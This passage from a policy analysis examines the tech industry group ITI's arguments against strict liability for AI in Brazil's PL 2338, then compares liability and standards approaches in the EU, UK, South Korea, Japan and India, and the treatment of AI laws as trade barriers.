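The dispute in Brazil was about compensation. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm even if it had not been careless. ITI preferred the fault-based rule in Bill 21/2020, an earlier AI bill that the Chamber of Deputies had passed. Its argument against strict liability ran as follows:

1. Many people contribute to an AI system, including developers, distributors, deployers and users, and some of them don't know that the others exist.
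2. It is therefore unclear whom the law should treat as the final producer.
3. Much of the software is open source, meaning that anyone may use and change it, and hundreds or thousands of people may have written parts of it.
4. If all of them were strictly liable, many would stop contributing, particularly small developers.
5. Legislators should therefore look for specific gaps in existing law before they write new rules on liability.

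ITI illustrated this with a developer who makes a small improvement to an image-recognition framework. Other people build the framework into products ranging from trivial ones to software that detects tumours in MRI scans. The developer may never learn that the code ended up in a high-risk system. If the software misses a tumour, it would be unfair to make that developer pay, and the threat of having to pay would discourage useful work.

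The example is a good argument against making every contributor liable, but strict liability does not require that. A car also contains parts from many suppliers. Product liability law can make the manufacturer pay an injured driver and then let it recover money from the supplier of a faulty brake. An AI law could likewise hold the company that sells the tumour detector liable. ITI itself said that complex value chains are not unique to AI, which weakens the case for treating AI differently from cars.

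ITI's advice to look for gaps first is sensible, since a new liability rule can conflict with older ones. But it set a demanding condition by asking that legislators have solid evidence that AI had harmed consumers in ways existing law did not adequately redress. Such evidence can be hard to collect if victims cannot discover what happened to them, because a woman who never learns that software rejected her will not bring the case that reveals the gap.

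### Had nobody sought strict liability?

ITI also told the Senate that no other government, not even the European Union, had sought to apply strict liability to AI systems, and that Brazil would harm innovation by doing so.

This was wrong about the EU. On 20 October 2020, about twenty months before ITI's submission, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft regulation would have required these operators to carry insurance and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. For other AI systems, liability would have remained fault-based, but operators would have had to show they were not at fault.

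ITI's claim was about what governments had sought, and the European Parliament, one of the EU's main institutions, had sought exactly such a rule. ITI could fairly have claimed that no such rule was in force in the EU. The Parliament cannot formally propose most EU laws, and the European Commission, which can, had not taken up the idea by June 2022.

In September 2022, three months after ITI's submission, the European Commission proposed two directives. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept liability based on fault but made it easier for claimants to prove causation. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that its fault led to the system's output. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a law firm's think tank that more than 85 companies help to fund, explained this rule in comments on Brazil's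 bill. The Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older ones. The new directive came out of the EU's revision of its product liability rules, and ITI had recommended the consultation on that revision as a model for Brazil.

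The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer who improved the framework in ITI's tumour example would not have to pay. A company that built the framework into a commercial product could be liable if the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the defect, though a court may presume it when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

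The directive is narrower than the Parliament's proposal in some ways. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on other law.

### The liability clause in PL 2338

The jurists who received ITI's submission chose strict liability anyway. Their draft became the 2023 text of PL 2338. Article 27 made the supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system strictly liable, "to the extent of their participation in the damage", in the translation CIPL used. For other systems, it presumed fault unless the company could disprove it. A company could escape liability by proving that it had not put the system into circulation, or that the victim, a third party or an outside event was the sole cause of the damage.

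This clause was narrower than the rule ITI had warned about. A "supplier" was someone who developed a system to market it or use it in a service under their own name or brand. The volunteer who improved an image-recognition framework would probably not have qualified, but someone who gave away a complete system might have, because the definition included systems supplied free of charge.

The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 no longer had this two-part rule. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, compares the versions. Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, sets out the clauses that replaced it:

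- Article 35 leaves harm to consumers to the Consumer Protection Code.
- Article 36 leaves other harm to the Civil Code and special laws, and tells courts to consider the system's autonomy and risk and the kind of parties involved.
- Article 37 requires judges to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome.

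Zanatta and Rielli reported in December 2024 that the rules on civil liability had been "maintained", but they were comparing the committee's final text with the November version. Mulholland compares the Senate's text with the jurists' draft, so both accounts can be right. The main change probably came earlier in the Senate's work.

The Senate's text is closer to ITI's request to rely on existing law, but it does not abolish strict liability. Brazil's consumer code already holds manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and its Civil Code imposes similar liability for inherently risky activities. A rejected job applicant might still win without proving carelessness, but she would not know in advance which rule the court would apply.

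No available evidence shows that ITI caused the change. Mulholland argues that the new wording serves economic interests opposed to stricter liability, but she names no company or association. Zanatta and Rielli identify Brazil's National Confederation of Industry as the lobby behind another change, the removal of protections for workers.

The Senate's wording is the latest known version of the liability clause, because the Chamber of Deputies had not settled its own by the middle of 2026. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that in June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur was still drafting his report. An advisory council of Congress was still debating the bill on 3 August, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

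### Can injured people prove their case?

Mulholland begins her argument for stricter rules with the victim's lack of information. She describes a professional voice artist who sued over an advertising campaign that he said used his voice without permission. The advertiser had used a Microsoft AI tool, and the trial judge dismissed the claim on the ground that the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024, an appeal court in São Paulo overturned the decision and ordered experts to compare the voices. Mulholland points out that someone in his position can hardly prove that a model was trained on his voice, because only the developer knows what was in the training data.

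The case shows why ITI's preferred rule could leave people without compensation. But strict liability would have solved only part of the problem, because it removes the need to prove carelessness, and the voice artist's main difficulty was proving the connection between his voice and the advertisement. Article 37 may help him more, because it can shift the burden of proving causation too. Mulholland considers it the Senate text's most significant innovation, but she thinks it is incomplete because it gives judges no criteria for deciding when proof is too difficult, and claimants who can afford technical experts may benefit most.

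She also argues that strict liability does more to prevent harm. A fault-based rule gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company may stop once it has done enough to look careful in court. Under strict liability, it has to pay for the harm its system causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to keep testing before release as long as the tests cost less than the harm they prevent.

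Companies can also spread the cost of harm in ways an injured person cannot. If a hiring tool ranks 500,000 applicants a year and causes 50 of them 20,000 reais of harm each, the total is 1 million reais, or 2 reais per applicant. The developer could add that to its price or buy insurance. Its contract with the employer could also require the employer to pay for harm caused by the employer's own cut-off. CIPL generally wanted operators that had acted reasonably to pay only for their own negligence, and it accepted that contracts would play an important part in dividing liability.

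Insurance is harder to get when one fault affects many people at once. If 300 employers use the same model, a single error can produce thousands of claims in the same month, and an insurer with little past data may charge a high premium or refuse cover. Large developers could probably cover these costs, but a small firm might not be able to. An unpaid open-source contributor has no customers to charge and no contract with the hospital that uses the code. A strict liability law would therefore need an exemption like the EU's to protect the people ITI was worried about.

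## Binding law, voluntary standards and pressure for similar rules

ITI told Brazil's Senate in 2022 that whether to regulate AI was a question of "scope and calibration between hard law, co-regulation ..." rather than a yes-or-no choice. Hard law is binding, and the state enforces it. Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims and industry writes many of the detailed rules. Soft law consists of voluntary guidance and codes of conduct.

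The policy recommendations attached to the submission suggest roughly this order:

1. Find out which existing laws already apply to the use of AI in question.
2. Explain how companies can use AI in compliance with those laws.
3. If a gap remains, look first to voluntary international standards to fill it.
4. Write new rules only where they are still necessary.

ITI thought the second step might matter more than finding gaps. Customers in heavily regulated industries hesitate to use AI because they don't know what the law allows. A bank, for example, might leave a good fraud detector unused. Clear guidance from its regulator would help without adding any new duty.

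ITI warned that binding law could delay useful technology and slow Brazil's economic growth. If Brazil did legislate, ITI wanted the law to name outcomes, such as fairness and accuracy, and let organisations choose how to reach them. It opposed numerical targets because these outcomes can conflict. For example, a hiring tool might screen 100 men, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 women, 60 of whom are qualified. If it picks 50 qualified people from each group, men and women have the same chance of an interview, but the tool rejects ten qualified women and no qualified men.

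ITI is right that a single fairness target would suit some cases badly. But if the law required only "fairness", a company could choose whichever measure its tool passed, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. ITI looked to standards bodies for much of the detail on measures and targets.

### How an AI standard comes about

Both filings recommend the work of SC 42, the joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC that writes AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the Standards Council of Canada. A standard usually goes through these stages:

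1. Someone, often a national body, proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the project, and at least five must name experts to work on it.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. Employers usually pay for the experts' time.
3. National bodies send comments, and the group revises the draft until no important objection persists.
4. Each country casts one vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
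5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

Writing standards takes time. In its March 2021 recommendations, ITI noted that SC 42 had started on a standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO/IEC 5339, the guide that ITI had recommended to Canada, came out in January 2024.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum error rate. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, but the certificate doesn't show that the company's hiring tool treats women fairly. ITI itself warned Brazil that compulsory certification could create "a misplaced sense of security" and that a test before release may reveal little about how a system behaves later.

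### Why ITI says that standards open markets

ITI told the Canadian committee that the broad adoption of international standards "reduces market access barriers". For example, a small firm selling diagnostic software in six countries would pay C$300,000 if each country required its own C$50,000 test, but only C$50,000 if all six accepted the same test. A large company would save money too, but it could have afforded all six tests, so the small firm may gain more.

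The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory product rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. It is unclear how far the agreement applies to AI laws, because it covers goods and companies deliver much AI as an online service.

ITI asked for AIDA to recognise such standards but did not specify the legal effect. A sentence in the act's statement of purposes would have changed little, while making a standard compulsory would have meant it was no longer voluntary. Parliament could also have presumed that a company following a named standard met the corresponding duty, as the EU does with certain European standards. That would have given companies more certainty, but it would also have let a committee that Canadians do not elect decide part of the law's content.

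### Who writes the standards and who follows them

Critics of this approach object that companies dominate standards bodies. Each country has one vote in SC 42, but the vote comes after the experts have written the text. A large technology company can pay staff to attend meetings for years, which few consumer groups can afford.

ITI sponsors INCITS, the committee that organises American participation in SC 42, and Oxman sits on the board of ANSI, which runs SC 42's secretariat. Neither role lets ITI decide what a standard contains, but ITI was recommending a process that it and its members know well.

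Neither filing answers the objection directly. ITI wrote that standards should not favour a particular technique or impose one nation's culture. An industry could still dominate a committee without violating either principle.

Voluntary rules also bind only those who accept them, and an employer that doesn't care about bias is the least likely to adopt a standard on it. ITI came closest to answering this in its Brazilian submission, where it predicted that good practice would spread through a "race to the top" and that customers and business partners would demand proper controls. That may work when the buyer bears the risk and can check the product. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy diagnostic software without a certificate. But job applicants don't choose the software that screens them, so they can't reward a careful supplier. Market pressure is therefore weak in hiring, which ITI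 itself considers a high-risk use.

### The British white paper

The UK government's white paper of March 2023 created no AI regulator. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

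If a bank uses AI to approve loans, the Financial Conduct Authority can examine how it treats customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office can examine how it uses their data. The government also planned a central team to coordinate the regulators and look for gaps. The science and technology department's response to its white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (DSIT, 2024), asked several regulators to publish their plans by 30 April 2024.

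In its Canadian brief, ITI cited the UK white paper and the EU's AI Act as evidence that governments had largely accepted a risk-based approach. Only the AI Act imposed binding duties. The citation therefore supports ITI's request to state a risk-based purpose in AIDA, but does not show that ITI preferred the British method to legislation. The British method is closer to ITI's advice to Brazil, since it starts with existing law.

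DSIT also reported that more than half of those who answered the consultation question on redress for AI harms considered the existing routes inadequate. More than half supported a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. DSIT concluded that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and it made a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems. But it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating. The UK government, whose paper ITI cited, therefore regarded voluntary measures as right only for the time being.

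DSIT's list of 207 named respondents includes Microsoft and JEITA, ITI's Japanese partner in TECH7. It does not include ITI, which had told Canada that it took part in British consultations. The list covers only the online survey, and DSIT also analysed 150 emailed responses without listing the senders, so ITI may have responded by email.

### Oxman's statement with techUK

In September 2025, before President Trump's state visit to the UK, techUK published a joint statement by Oxman and its chief executive, Julian David. They asked the British and American governments to cooperate on "regulatory approaches" that would speed up the development and adoption of trustworthy AI. They also called for a comprehensive digital trade agreement, which they called the "crown jewels" of the partnership, and argued that it would give investors certainty and keep data flowing between the countries.

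The statement doesn't mention the white paper or take a position on binding AI law. Its request for regulatory cooperation is one item in a list that also includes energy, computing power, skills and supply chains.

A digital trade agreement could still limit what an AI law may require. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, except when a regulator needs the code for a specific investigation. ITI's request to rule out compulsory disclosure under AIDA went further than this treaty, which already bound Canada, because it contained no such exception. Oxman and David did not ask for a source-code clause, but if a British-American agreement contained one, Parliament could not change it without American consent.

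### What South Korea requires

There is no known ITI filing or statement by Oxman on the Korean, Japanese or Indian measures. Other organisations objected to particular provisions of Korea's AI Basic Act. The Act's main duties are listed below.

| Provision | Who or what it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending | Manage risks, explain results where technically possible, and provide human oversight |
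| Large-model safety | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor safety incidents |
| Labelling | Companies that offer generative AI | Tell users in advance and mark the output as AI-generated |
| Domestic representative | Foreign companies with no Korean office that exceed a size threshold | Appoint someone in Korea to deal with the authorities |

The act itself lists the high-impact areas, which is what ITI had asked of Canada. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, shows that the list includes student assessment in schools. The list ends with a clause that lets a presidential decree add other areas, so companies still can't be sure which systems the act will cover in future. CCIA wanted the decree to define its terms more precisely.

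The threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the total computation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

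ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) called both the compute threshold and the labelling duty "blunt". The think tank preferred oversight of how systems perform. Computation is a poor measure of danger because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. A regulator could use the threshold to decide which models to test, without treating every model above it as dangerous.

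BSA asked the ministry to withdraw amendments that would have made the transparency rules more complex. A label's value depends on who sees the output. It can protect someone who comes across a fake video of a politician, but it gives little information to an office worker who has just asked a chatbot to draft a letter.

Korean civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that they considered the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry argued that it would hinder competitiveness. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), which is 0.003% of one trillion won in revenue. A fine that small can hardly make a large company less competitive, so industry's argument must depend on the cost of compliance and uncertainty about who is covered.

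Companies also have a one-year grace period to adjust, according to Chung (2026) in *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*. MLex reports in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* that the science ministry has begun an early review of the act with industry, academics and civil society.

Korea's law complicates the argument for similar rules. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that Korea initially moved towards a general framework like the EU's, while the United States largely kept to rules for particular sectors and uses. If more countries followed the EU, their laws would become more interoperable, but many companies would see them as more burdensome. ITI wants rules that are both similar and flexible, but a government can bring its rules closer to other countries' without making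 them flexible.

### Japan and India

Japan's AI promotion law is closer to ITI's general advice. It expects companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights. The government can then give guidance but cannot impose fines, so the law's effect depends largely on whether companies care about their reputation and their relations with ministries. A foreign firm with little business in Japan may care less about these.

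India's guidelines follow almost the same order as ITI's recommendations to Brazil. They rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, and suggest targeted amendments where these leave gaps. They also encourage voluntary commitments by industry. Many governments and associations recommend the same sequence, so the resemblance is not evidence that ITI influenced India's guidelines.

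### AI laws as trade barriers

American companies can also challenge a foreign AI law through their own government. Each year, the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, asks for comments on foreign trade barriers and publishes a report on them. According to CCIA (2025), these comments are one of the main bases for deciding what goes into the report, and the report helps set the agenda for enforcement. CCIA's own submission listed 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries, with "potential challenges to the development of AI" as one category (CCIA, 2025).

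ITI is not known to have made its own submission to this process, but it co-signed a memo criticising the 2024 report, the National Foreign Trade Council's *USTR’s Flawed Approach to Digital Trade in the 2024 National Trade Estimate* (2024). The signatories, including BSA and CCIA, argued that USTR's approach to digital trade would hurt American exports and let other countries shape the rules. The memo is evidence that ITI wanted USTR to take digital barriers seriously, but it doesn't show that ITI considered any particular AI law a barrier. In its Brazilian submission, ITI had asked only that AI rules avoid "unnecessary international barriers", which implies that some barriers may be necessary.

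Korea has faced this kind of pressure over its digital rules. In an August 2025 letter published by CCIA (2025), trade associations urged the US Commerce Secretary to seek "commercially meaningful outcomes" there. Korea later promised that its rules on network fees, online platforms and data flows would not disadvantage American companies, according to MLex's *South Korea commits to non-discrimination pledge on digital rules*. AI is not one of those three subjects, but Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, expects AI rules to come up in future tariff negotiations.

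USTR (2026) published its latest report on 31 March 2026, with a new section on AI in Korea that concerned public purchasing. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, USTR complained that Korea had shut American companies out of contracts for AI infrastructure, citing restrictions on bids for high-performance chips.

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, objects to treating laws that protect the public as trade barriers. Its comments to USTR included AI laws such as the EU's among the digital policies at stake. Public Citizen's *National Trade Estimate Report*, a page collecting its work on the subject, argues that a trade policy for workers and consumers must start from the public interest. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, similarly argued that India's digital rules protect citizens' rights and fair competition, and that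 the United States should respect each state's sovereign right to regulate.

Both sides have a point, depending on the provision. If Korea keeps American chips out of a public tender because they are American, it discriminates, and a trade complaint is an ordinary response. The labelling duty applies to Korean and foreign companies alike. It may cost foreign companies more because their other markets have different rules, but any national law can have that effect. If that alone made a law an unfair barrier, few governments could regulate AI before their trading partners did.

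The duty to appoint a domestic representative is a harder case because it falls only on foreign companies. Korean companies already have someone in the country whom the authorities can question or fine, so the duty largely puts foreign companies in the same position. It would be easier to call it protectionist if the representative had to be a Korean competitor or if the size threshold were low enough to include small foreign firms with few Korean users.

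Public Citizen's objection is strongest when a government threatens tariffs over a law that treats everyone equally. Korea might then weaken a rule on hiring software to protect its car exports, even if the rule was sound. Korean job applicants would bear the risk, although they had no part in the negotiation. Common standards could prevent some of these disputes by making compliance cheaper, but they can't settle how much protection applicants should have.
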